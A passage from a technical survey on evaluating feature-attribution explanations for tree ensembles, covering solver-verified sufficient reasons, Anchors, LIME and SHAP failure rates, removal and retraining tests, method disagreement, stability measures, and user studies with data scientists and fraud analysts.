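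*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applies this approach to XGBoost. Its example is a model that sorts zoo animals into seven classes, using one tree per class and one split per tree. The model predicts the class with the highest score. The mammal tree outputs 0.36 for an animal that gives milk, and the bird tree outputs 0.29 for an animal with feathers. Every other tree output is lower.

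For a bear, the procedure first removes "no feathers". The mammal score still beats the bird score, so the procedure leaves that value out. When it also removes "gives milk", the solver finds a feathered animal without milk, which the model classifies as a bird, so the procedure restores "gives milk". No other value is needed, so the sufficient reason is that the bear gives milk.

The model also classifies a pit viper as a reptile. The Anchors explanation was a rule about hair, milk, teeth and fins, but a toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. Ignatiev and colleagues repaired the rule by trying to remove the features outside it first, to keep as much of it as possible. The repaired rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

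The repaired rule leaves out venom, the only feature that the reptile tree tests. Once the six values are fixed, the reptile score is at least −0.0445 and every other class scores −0.0537 or less, so the model classifies even a non-venomous snake as a reptile. The rule correctly guarantees the prediction, but it does not show what raised the viper's reptile score.

A sufficient reason also does not guarantee how confident the model is. In a small model of iris flowers from Chagas and colleagues, one flower's petal width alone fixes its predicted class, but the probability of the other class is 0.7% or 4.7%, depending on petal length. In a large ensemble, the same reason could cover both near-certain and borderline cases. To address this, they use the solver to compute the least confident score among the covered inputs, and they drop a feature only if that score stays beyond a limit the user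 sets. On boosted trees, ordinary sufficient reasons often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the explained row. The stricter version guaranteed more, with only slightly longer explanations.

### Anchors and LIME on five datasets

Ignatiev and colleagues trained XGBoost models with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3 on five datasets. For every distinct row, they generated one explanation with Anchors and one with LIME, then had the solver search for a counterexample to each.

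LIME produces weights, so its output had to be converted into a rule. A sufficient reason was computed for the row, LIME was set to select the same number of features, and the row's values for those features were treated as the rule. The sizes of the weights were not used after that. The table gives the share of explanations that fail for at least one input, and the average number of features in an Anchors rule and in the sufficient reason that the solver made from it.

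| Dataset | Anchors fails somewhere | LIME fails somewhere | Features in Anchors rule | Features in sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

LIME failed less often than Anchors on four datasets, but the comparison favours LIME because its rules were longer. They were the same length as the solver's, about twice as long as the Anchors rules on Compas and four times as long on German credit, and a rule with more conditions covers fewer inputs that could contradict it. Some of LIME's correct rules were also longer than necessary, and these made up 20.6% of all its explanations on Compas. On German credit, only one explanation in a thousand from either method was both correct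 and free of unnecessary features.

The loan model was the exception because it was simple. One or two features usually determined the predicted class, and Anchors found them 97% of the time.

These failure rates are compatible with the precision that Anchors aims for. With 21 yes-or-no features, a rule that fixes two of them covers 524,288 combinations, and a single exception is enough to fail the test, whether the rule holds for 95% of inputs or only half. On the reoffending data, Anchors rules for the 400-tree model were right for 94.8% of the test rows they covered, yet 99.4% of the rules for the smaller model had at least one exception. Anchors rules often describe a strong tendency, but they usually don't hold for every possible input.

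LIME has a different defence, because it was never meant to name a sufficient set of features. If its explanation fails the check, its top features do not determine the class, but they may still have the largest local effects.

### Counterexamples that could never occur

The solver treats every combination of feature values as possible, so some counterexamples describe people who cannot exist. Suppose the four-leaf tree in the example forest split on X3, the exact duplicate of X2, instead of X2. For a person in cell C, X1 and X2 would no longer be sufficient, because the solver could set X3 below 0 while X2 stayed above 0. The trees would then output 1 and 2.03, and their average, 1.515, counts as high. No row can have X2 and X3 on opposite sides of 0, but the sufficient reason would still have to include all three features.

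Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, excluded unrealistic inputs by extracting rules from the training data and giving them to the solver as constraints. In census data, for instance, a person whose relationship is "husband" must be married. They kept only rules that had no exceptions in the training data, and these rules were about 99% accurate on average on unseen data.

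They tested 62 versions of 24 datasets with boosted trees (25 per class, with a depth of 3), decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules, and neural networks with two-valued weights. To convert SHAP and LIME into rules, they kept every feature whose weight had the sign that supports the prediction. With impossible inputs excluded, most results for the three kinds of model together were above 80% correct for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. The averages for boosted trees alone were:

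| Method | Correct over all combinations | Correct with impossible inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| Anchors | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| LIME | 38.3% | 60.6% |

Impossible inputs therefore explain much of the failure, but not all of it. Even with the constraints, more than a quarter of Anchors rules and more than a third of LIME's for boosted trees had a counterexample.

SHAP's high score is partly due to the length of its rules. They had no size limit, and a rule that lists every feature supporting the prediction is more likely to be sufficient than a short one. Yu and colleagues found that most of the correct explanations from all three methods were much longer than necessary. A lender who reported only the top two SHAP features could not rely on the 93.8% score.

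Excluding impossible inputs also shortened the sufficient reasons. For boosted trees, the average size of the smallest ones fell from 5.0 features to 2.8 on the income data and from 6.0 to 4.0 on the reoffending data. Contrastive explanations grew from 1.1 features to 2.1 on the income data, because a change to one feature may require a change to another. For example, if a separated man becomes married, his relationship also changes from "not in family" to "husband".

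Yu and colleagues extracted an average of nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, so a real person might break one, and the solver would then ignore that person as a possible counterexample. Their software can list the rules an explanation depends on, so that someone who knows the subject can check them.

### The logical objection to SHAP

Sufficient reasons also provide a yes-or-no test of whether a feature matters. A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values mislead people because they can contradict this test. In their example, a decision tree outputs 0 for a row whose four yes-or-no features are all 0. The only sufficient reason consists of features 2, 3 and 4, so feature 1 is irrelevant, yet it has the largest absolute Shapley value.

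The error can also go the other way. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a function of four yes-or-no features that outputs 0 for the row (0, 0, 1, 1). That output has two sufficient reasons, one made up of features 1 and 2 and the other of features 2 and 4. Feature 3 appears in neither but has a Shapley value of 0.083, while feature 4 appears in one and has a value of exactly 0. Both examples use exact Shapley values, so more sampling would not correct them.

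The example model has the same problem. X1 is irrelevant in cell A, but its interventional SHAP value there is −0.195. The value is the same if SHAP explains the class (1 for high, 0 for low) instead of the output. The problem is not limited to classes, since *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs examples where SHAP values mislead although both the features and the predictions are continuous.

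SHAP can be defended on the grounds that it is meant to divide the difference between a prediction and the model's average output among the features, not to test which features determine the predicted class. This justifies the calculation, but not the common reading of a SHAP value as evidence that the feature affected a particular person's result.

A second reply is that relevance is too coarse a test, since it ignores how much a feature changes the output within a class. In cell D, X2 is logically irrelevant, but moving it below 0 would raise the output by 0.03. The criticism is fair, but it does little to justify the SHAP value of −0.175 for X2, which is almost six times the size of the real effect.

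Critics of SHAP have also proposed repairs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the value function v, not to Shapley's averaging, and replaces v. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), by Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva, proposes similar changes to the SHAP software. The simplest suitable v is 1 if the known features are sufficient for the class and 0 otherwise. In cell A, this gives X1 a score of 0 and X2 a score of 1, as the logical test requires. But each feature gets one half in both B and C, although either feature is sufficient in B and both are necessary in C. The repaired scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features, but they still reduce the reasons to one number per feature.

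The objection proves that there are arbitrarily many misleading cases, but it does not establish how often they arise in trained ensembles. The 93.8% for SHAP does not establish this either, because a sufficient list of features can still include irrelevant ones.

### How large a forest a solver can handle

Exact checking is hard in the worst case. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that deciding whether a set of values is a sufficient reason for a random forest's prediction is D^P-complete. It requires showing both that no counterexample exists and that one appears whenever any value is dropped, and each of these tasks is hard. Their encoding nevertheless handled forests of realistic size and was usually faster than a leading heuristic method.

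Sufficient reasons are also practical to compute for shallow boosted ensembles. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, computing one for boosted trees took 80 milliseconds on average, compared with 98 for LIME, 351 for Anchors and 6 for SHAP. Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is harder. On German credit, Ignatiev and colleagues needed an average of 8 seconds to repair an Anchors rule and 63 seconds to find a smallest reason, which had 6.3 features instead of 9.0.

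Those timings do not apply to large forests. An ensemble of 50 trees of depth 3 has at most 400 leaves, whereas 500 deep trees with 1,000 leaves each have 500,000, and every leaf adds a constraint. Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose optimisation solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, but they still consider scale an important challenge. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) instead converts the forest into a logical circuit once and then queries the circuit. Yu and colleagues caution that an older conversion, into decision diagrams, tends to grow very rapidly in size as features are added.

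A time limit lets analysts use the solver on a model too large for a complete answer. If the solver runs out of time while testing whether a feature can be removed, the analyst keeps it. The final set still guarantees the class, but it may contain more features than necessary and, for a very large forest, nearly all the features.

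## Removing features, and comparing methods with each other

Exact checks can take too long on a large forest, and planted signals exist only in data researchers generate. On real models, researchers usually remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If those features mattered, the output should change. This works on an ensemble of any size, but the score depends on how researchers measure the change and what they replace the removed values with.

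### Scores that rank the same explanation differently

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight such scores. Two of the best known come from work on text classifiers:

- *Comprehensiveness* is the model's output minus its output after removing the named features. Higher is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the model's output minus its output when only the named features remain. Lower is better.

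Suppose a two-tree ensemble adds 0.5 to a borrower's risk score if conditions P and Q both hold, and 0.4 if condition R holds. A borrower who meets all three conditions gets a score of 0.9. Removing a condition means treating it as not met.

| Explanation names | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

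P does better on comprehensiveness and R does better on sufficiency, although the example involves no sampling or approximation.

A removal curve covers the whole ranking instead of one set of features. The researcher removes the features one at a time in ranked order and averages the drops. *H-Sets* (2026), a study of image classifiers, gives the formula for L removals:

score = (1 ÷ (L + 1)) × sum over k from 1 to L of (original output − output after removing the top k)

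The exact SHAP values, relative to a borrower who meets no conditions, are 0.40 for R and 0.25 each for P and Q. Removing features in the order R, P, Q gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, and a score of 2.2 ÷ 4 = 0.55. The order P, R, Q scores better, at 0.575, even though it contradicts the SHAP ranking.

SHAP does even worse on a measure that correlates the attributions with the changes in output. Removing P, Q or R alone lowers the output by 0.5, 0.5 or 0.4 respectively, and the correlation between these drops and the SHAP values is −1, the lowest possible score. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the same scale for its version of the test.

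*Infidelity* is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict each change in output. Attributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 to P, Q and R exactly predict the effect of removing any one condition, so their infidelity is 0, against 0.042 for SHAP. If the researcher removes two conditions at a time, SHAP still scores 0.042, but the other attributions score 0.083 because they count the joint effect of P and Q twice. Which explanation scores better depends on how many features the researcher removes at once.

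### What replaces a removed feature

Most models need a value in every column, so removing a feature means replacing its value. Lundberg and colleagues used three replacements: the feature's average, values from random training rows, and a value estimated from the person's other features.

If the inputs to the example model are spread evenly within each cell, X1 averages −0.10 and X2 averages 0.16, so a person with average values falls in cell C. The table shows how much this choice matters by giving the change in output under two of the replacements.

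| Cell | Output | Remove X1: average | Remove X1: random rows | Remove X2: average | Remove X2: random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.03 | 0 | 0 | −1.03 | −0.68 |
| B | 2.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| C | 1 | 0 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.35 |
| D | 2 | −1 | −0.60 | 0 | +0.01 |

For someone in cell C, replacing either feature with its average doesn't change the prediction, because they are already on the same side of both thresholds as the average person. Any explanation would score zero. If the lender declines only cell C, the test would fail for the declined applicants, who are owed a reason.

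Yes-or-no columns have the same problem. If 30% of applicants are self-employed, the column's average is 0.3, and a tree that splits at 0.5 treats 0.3 as "no". Replacing the column with its average therefore has the same effect as changing every self-employed applicant's value to "no" and leaving the others as they were.

Replacing values with random ones avoids this but produces rows unlike any in the training data, which is the main flaw of removal tests. Only 1% of people are in cell B, but when random values replace X1 for someone in cell A, 40% of the altered rows land in cell B. A tree still gives an answer for these rows, because every row ends in some leaf. If the model again output 5 in cell B, removing X1 would raise the output by 1.19, while removing X2 would lower it by only 0.68. X1 would look like the more important feature for people in cell A because of a leaf that almost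 no real person reaches. A researcher who sees only the change in output can't tell whether the feature matters for realistic inputs or the altered row was unusual.

Estimating the missing value from the other features gives more plausible rows. Lundberg and colleagues point out that it avoids rows such as a patient with anaemia and a normal red-cell measurement. But it also favours explanations that credit correlated features. Suppose the table includes X3, an exact duplicate of X2, and the model never uses X3. If a researcher removes X2, the estimate from X3 restores the same value and the output does not change, so an explanation that correctly named X2 would score zero.

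### The TreeExplainer benchmark

Lundberg and colleagues ran the largest set of removal tests on tree models to support their TreeExplainer software. They compared eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, using three types of model and three datasets, one from real kidney patients and two synthetic.

Eighteen of the metrics come from combining three choices. The researchers either kept or removed the top features. They ranked features by how much they raised the output, by how much they lowered it, or by absolute size. They filled the gaps in one of the three ways above. For each combination, they plotted the model's output, or its accuracy if features were ranked by absolute size, at eleven stages of removal and took the area under the curve. They averaged the results over 100 test rows for each of ten models trained on different splits of the data.

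TreeExplainer did best overall on all three datasets, ahead of Saabas's path method and the methods that work with any model. Saabas's method came closer to TreeExplainer as the number of trees grew, which the theory predicts.

TreeSHAP's inventors designed the tests, so it matters which ones favour it by construction. The three metrics not based on removal are running time, whether the attributions add up to the output, and whether the method guarantees consistency. TreeSHAP has the last two by design, and Sarpong and Commey point out that methods whose values always add up pass such a check trivially. Six of the removal tests replace removed features with values from random rows, which is also how interventional SHAP treats unknown features. This gives SHAP an advantage over methods that define "unknown" differently, though it doesn't guarantee that SHAP wins, as the example with P, Q and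 R shows. The published chart also rescales each metric so that the best method gets the top colour and the worst gets the bottom one, which hides how large the differences were.

Lundberg and colleagues also compared the methods with human judgment. They asked 33 people, recruited online, to divide a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache for three patients under each of four small models. Fever and cough each added 2 points, some models added 6 more for certain combinations, and headache never counted. If a model added the 6 points for having both fever and cough, a patient with both scored 10, and an even split gave fever and cough 5 each. The Shapley-based methods matched the participants' consensus in all 12 scenarios, while Saabas's method differed from it in several scenarios where the symptoms interacted.

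This is good evidence that people find the Shapley division fair when they understand the whole model, but it does not show whether the division gives an accurate idea of an ensemble that nobody can understand directly.

### What a flat curve means

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited models that predict the severity of malnutrition in regions of Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the top k features with their averages and calculated

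fidelity = 1 − |original output − new output| ÷ |original output|

The table gives the average fidelity over 30 test rows.

| Model and explanation | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |

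A score near 1 in Ralinirina and colleagues' formula means that the output barely changed, although they describe it as a sign that the removed features matter. The forest's output therefore changed by 14% after three removals and by 24% after 82. XGBoost's output changed by 38% after three removals and did not change further after 79 more.

They attribute the flat curve to overconfidence. XGBoost's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they argue that its output would shift by about the same amount whichever features they removed. But the curve would also be flat if the model relied on only a few features and the explanation ranked those first. Removing three features at random would help to separate these possibilities, but the audit has no such baseline. If the output also changed by 38%, the ranking would be no better than chance, and if it hardly changed, the top three features would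 be the ones that mattered.

An average can also hide what happened to individual rows. A fidelity of 0.62 could mean that every prediction fell by 38%, or that 38% of predictions fell to almost nothing while the rest stayed the same. The second is plausible for an overconfident model because, as in cell C, rows that the model classifies like the average row keep their class and the others lose it.

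The end of the curve is little help in judging the explanation. With 82 of 83 features replaced, every row is almost identical to the average row, so the ranking hardly matters. The SHAP and LIME curves therefore end at the same value for each tree model.

The reversed reading also affects the audit's "trust score", which averages fidelity with a measure of stability. On a neural network, LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6% and SHAP's changed it by 16.1%, yet LIME received the higher trust score (0.812 against 0.729). TreeSHAP gave zero to every feature for some near-certain XGBoost predictions, and SHAP on XGBoost had the best stability score of any pairing of method and model in the audit. The dataset has only 253 records, so the exact figures may not generalise, but the problem with the formula does not depend on dataset size.

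### Retraining after each removal

Researchers can avoid strange inputs by deleting the columns and training a new model on those that remain. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test, called remove and retrain, for images in 2019. Liang and colleagues used a row-by-row version for Local MDI+.

Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, applied it to XGBoost models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The models used 13 features, such as the difficulty of the problem and the student's past accuracy. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value on one group of students and measured the retrained models' AUC on another. They also ranked the features by permutation importance and by split gain, XGBoost's version of impurity importance, and removed random features as a baseline. The full model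 had an AUC of 0.777 on the larger dataset of 2.6 million answers.

| Features removed | TreeSHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random (average of 10 draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

A lower AUC means the ranking found more useful features. TreeSHAP beat random removal at every step, here and on a second dataset from the same tutoring platform. It did not clearly beat the older rankings, and permutation importance did much better at seven features. Padi and colleagues concluded that any reasonable ranking passes this test and that TreeSHAP is not uniquely faithful.

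The test evaluates a single ranking for all students. Padi and colleagues did not check whether explanations for individual students were stable or faithful, and they call this check their most important unfinished work.

Retraining also tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. As with the regional method of Amoukou and Brunel, a forest retrained without X2 can use its duplicate, X3, and be just as accurate, so a correct explanation that names X2 would look worthless. A fall in accuracy is evidence that the removed columns held information the others lack. Lundberg and colleagues left retraining out of their benchmark because it can mislead in some situations.

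Padi and colleagues removed groups of related features together, which reduces this problem. Deleting both difficulty features lowered AUC by 0.056, and deleting all four measures of past performance lowered it by 0.044. An early version of one difficulty feature revealed each training row's correct answer. That version received about 36% of the total SHAP importance, while AUC on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The failed removal test led them to the error. The model may well have relied on this feature, as SHAP indicated, so the failed test was evidence of a fault in the data, not in the explanation.

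### How often methods disagree

Analysts often have no correct explanation to check against, so they run several methods and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said that explanations disagreed if the top features, their order or their direction differed. Almost none compared the sizes of the feature scores, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are different quantities.

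Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table shows them for the person in cell C under the four-leaf tree. Interventional SHAP gives X1 −0.395 and X2 −0.345, and path-dependent SHAP gives X1 −0.287 and X2 −0.453.

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 |
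| Sign agreement | Share that also have the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the rankings | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0 |

The first four scores use k = 2. There are only two features, so each top-2 list contains both of them and feature agreement must be perfect. With k = 1, it would be 0.

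This also affects some published results. On Compas, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two random lists of five would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two lists can score below 0.6. Feature agreement was one of the two measures with slightly higher scores. The other was pairwise rank agreement, on which two random rankings would average 0.5.

One study compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees. The methods disagreed about equally on the two tree ensembles, and more on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on Compas, which has seven. For a neural network trained on Compas, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple predictions. That figure does not apply to forests, because four of the six methods use gradients, which are useless for trees.

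A second group of 25 people, about half of them from universities, then saw pairs of explanations for the same Compas prediction. They judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of the pairs. When they were asked how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or were "don't know".

### The data can change which method looks best

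Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested six local methods on decision trees and random forests. They generated 24 datasets with two features each. The outcome depended on both features together in half of the datasets, and on only one feature, X1, in the other half. They varied the correlation between the features from 0 to 1 and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels.

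LIME and a similar local surrogate were least affected by noise and correlation, but they gave too much importance to irrelevant features. Saabas's method was most affected by noise. The three versions of SHAP gave similar explanations and were furthest from the right answers. Ayad and colleagues advise against the surrogates for data with irrelevant features and against Saabas's method for noisy data. Among the SHAP methods, they prefer TreeSHAP or a sampling version for speed.

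The importance values they treated as correct account for some of these results. When only X1 affected the outcome, they set the correct importance of X2 equal to its correlation with X1. But when the labels weren't flipped, a single tree split only on X1 at every level of correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, an explanation faithful to that tree would give X2 zero importance and be marked down because the target was 0.9. The advice is therefore more useful for learning about the data than for checking what a forest does.

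The most stable method varied across four real datasets. LIME was the most stable on German credit and the least stable on heart disease, where the SHAP methods and Saabas's were the most stable. Ayad and colleagues also report that, on income data with 11 features, most methods shared 90% of their top ten features. Any two top-ten lists drawn from 11 features must share at least nine, so this agreement is the minimum possible.

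### Stability across four kinds of tree ensemble

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They added random noise of about 3% to a person's numerical features, recomputed the explanation 20 times, and calculated

stability = 1 − (weighted average change in the attributions ÷ weighted size of the original attributions)

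with negative results set to 0. The weight of a feature is proportional to 1 ÷ its rank, so changes to the top reasons count most. If two features have attributions of 0.4 and 0.2, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the weighted size is 0.333. If noise changes both attributions to 0.3, the weighted change is 0.1 and the stability is 0.70.

They applied this to 100 people in each of three datasets, on customer churn, credit and staff departures. They also retrained the models after adding synthetic examples of the rarer class, a common remedy for unbalanced data. The last column is the rank correlation between the stability of the explanations and the stability of the predictions.

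| Model | SHAP, average of all tests | SHAP, staff data | SHAP, staff data with synthetic rows | LIME, staff data | Correlation with prediction stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.936 | 0.772 | 0.745 | 0.72 |
| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.867 | 0.652 | 0.38 |
| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.936 | 0.700 | 0.524 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.761 | 0.669 | 0.44 |

LIME scored lower than SHAP for every model, partly because its random sampling changes the results from run to run. The four models ranked in the same order on the SHAP average when Văduva and colleagues tried four other ways of weighting the features.

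High stability isn't necessarily good, as the forest on the staff data shows. Before the researchers added synthetic rows, the forest's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it identified people who left, was 0.17. Adding the rows raised the score to 0.33 but lowered the stability of the forest's explanations from 0.936 to 0.772. The forest's correlation of 0.72 suggests that its explanations are stable largely because its outputs are.

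Explanations should change when the model's behaviour does. Suppose a tree splits at an income of 30,000 and an applicant earns 29,900. Adding 3% noise to copies of the applicant's data would move about 46% of them across the threshold, and a faithful explanation would differ between the two sides. A method that smoothed over the threshold would score higher on stability but describe the model less accurately.

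### Agreement on a wrong answer, disagreement between right ones

Methods can agree because they share the same error. In cell A, where X1 has no effect, partial dependence gives it −0.39, LIME at its default width gives −0.44 and interventional SHAP gives −0.195. All three values are negative, which wrongly suggests that X1 lowers the model's output for a person in this cell. The error arises because all three methods mix in the model's outputs for people whose X2 is above 0, where X1 does have an effect.

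Developers can also train a neural network so that explainers disagree less about it, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). Greater agreement may make such a model easier to work with, but that agreement isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right.

Disagreement between methods does not show that any of them has failed. Han and colleagues proved that no simple explanation is accurate in every neighbourhood, so methods that use different neighbourhoods will sometimes differ. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the explanations themselves, whose meaning is rarely specified. A list of features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and a list of numbers could be a ranking or a prediction of what happens when a feature changes. They argue that evaluators should decide what an explanation means, based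 on how people will use it, before choosing a score.

A borrower who meets conditions P, Q and R has good reason to ask for more than one of these explanations. If the borrower can fix only one condition, it should be P or Q, which would lower the risk score by 0.5, rather than R, which would lower it by 0.4. But for another borrower who meets only one condition, R would add 0.4 to the score, and P or Q would add nothing.

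## Studies of people and institutions that use local explanations

A borrower who wants to know which condition to fix is asking what the model would predict if something changed. Researchers have shown people explanations and asked them questions like this. They have also studied how fraud analysts, insurers and data scientists use explanations at work.

### Predicting what a model would do

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested explanations on simulated users before trying them on people. A simulated user is a small neural network that receives the same information a person would and learns from examples to answer the same question. If the network can't learn to answer the question from an explanation, a person probably can't either. For each type of explanation, 20 crowd workers answered 15 practice questions with feedback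 and then 15 test questions.

In one task, workers saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether making it longer would raise the price. The prices came from boosted trees (LightGBM models) trained on synthetic data with two features. Each question used a different model, so workers could not succeed by memorising one. In another task, workers had to say whether a model that predicts income had learned from faulty data, in which the average age replaced the real age of some high earners. The table shows the share of correct answers; guessing would give 50%.

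| Information given | Longer furniture: simulated user | Longer furniture: people | Faulty data: simulated user | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model, a sum of one-feature curves | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

SHAP values compare a piece of furniture with the average piece, not with a slightly longer one, so they do not show whether making it longer would raise its price. Suppose the price is 30 + (height − 12)² − (length − 12)², and lengths are spread evenly from 7 to 17. The SHAP value of length is then 8.33 − (length − 12)². This is +7.33 at lengths of both 11 and 13, but making the piece slightly longer raises the price at 11 and lowers it at 13. The slope of the price with respect to length is +2 at 11 and −2 at 13, so a method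 that estimates slopes can distinguish the two cases.

The task suited LIME because the synthetic functions were smooth and had no noise, and the researchers checked that the trained models looked smooth too. A forest with a few large jumps would have been harder for LIME to explain. Even on this task, workers with LIME averaged 30 points below the simulated user, because some of them learned to use the explanation and others did not.

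In the faulty-data task, SHAP went from worst to best, but only when users saw many explanations together. The simulated user was right 63% of the time with one explanation per question and always right with 1,000, so the workers saw scatter plots of 1,000 explanations. This is evidence that SHAP values help people inspect a whole model, but not that a single explanation helps the person it concerns.

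Chen and colleagues also simulated an earlier experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, in which people predicted a model's output. People were right 70.7% of the time without an explanation, 75.8% with Anchors and 81.9% with LIME, and only the gain from LIME was statistically significant. But that version of LIME also displayed the surrogate's prediction, so users could read off a likely answer. When Chen and colleagues showed only the feature weights, the simulated user's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3%, still above the 88.7% without an explanation.

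### Data scientists and insurance staff who trusted too much

The faulty-data task came from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). The study gave 11 data scientists a dataset with planted errors, a trained model, a tutorial and a tool for explaining the model. Five used SHAP with LightGBM, and six used an additive model with built-in plots. Four of the 11 noticed that the predictions spiked at age 38 because some ages had been replaced with that value. Three noticed that two columns both recorded education, which splits education's importance between them. Only one noticed that the data had three names for the same category of federal employee.

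The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many were inclined to deploy the model despite noticing something suspicious, even when shown manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do so. Because no group worked without a tool, the study does not show whether the tools helped people find errors, but it does show that people trusted plots they could not read.

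Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018), in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, saw the same trust at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Achmea had trained a model to find fraud among about 40,000 sick-leave policies, of which only 129 had a fraud label. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and contained 1.3 million decisions. Staff received only a score for each policy, so the researchers built two dashboards that explained the score in three ways:

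- a bar chart of each feature's contribution, calculated along the input's path through each tree, as in Saabas's method
- curves that showed how the score would change if one feature of the policy changed
- a short list of rules taken from the trees and simplified so that they held near the policy

The three explanations highlighted different features. Most of the curves were nearly flat because the model relied on combinations of features, and no single feature had much effect on a prediction. A bar chart can still show large contributions for these features because it divides their joint effect among them.

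Collaris and colleagues showed explanation dashboards to five fraud experts at one company, who liked them, especially the rules. Neither the experts nor the company's data scientists questioned the explanations, even when the researchers tried to provoke doubts. The experts also took the explanations as evidence of what causes fraud. The sample was small, and the study did not measure whether the experts made better decisions. The researchers warn that if users readily trust any explanation, asking them whether an explanation is good reveals little about its quality. This warning applies to many other studies too.

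One explanation exposed a fault in the data. A rule could include the seemingly absurd condition that an illness had lasted less than 50 years. The data used numbers such as 9999 for missing values, so the condition only separated real durations from missing ones. The rule may have been faithful to the model, but a fraud expert could not have understood it without knowing how the company stored its data.

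### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Studies can avoid the problem of trust by measuring decisions. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied three professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. A random forest scores each purchase, the system approves or rejects the clear cases, and the analysts decide the uncertain ones. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases with only the transaction data, 200 with the forest's score as well, and 300 for each of three explanation methods, with the data, the score and an explanation. The methods were TreeSHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which implements Saabas's method. Each explanation listed six of the model's 111 features.

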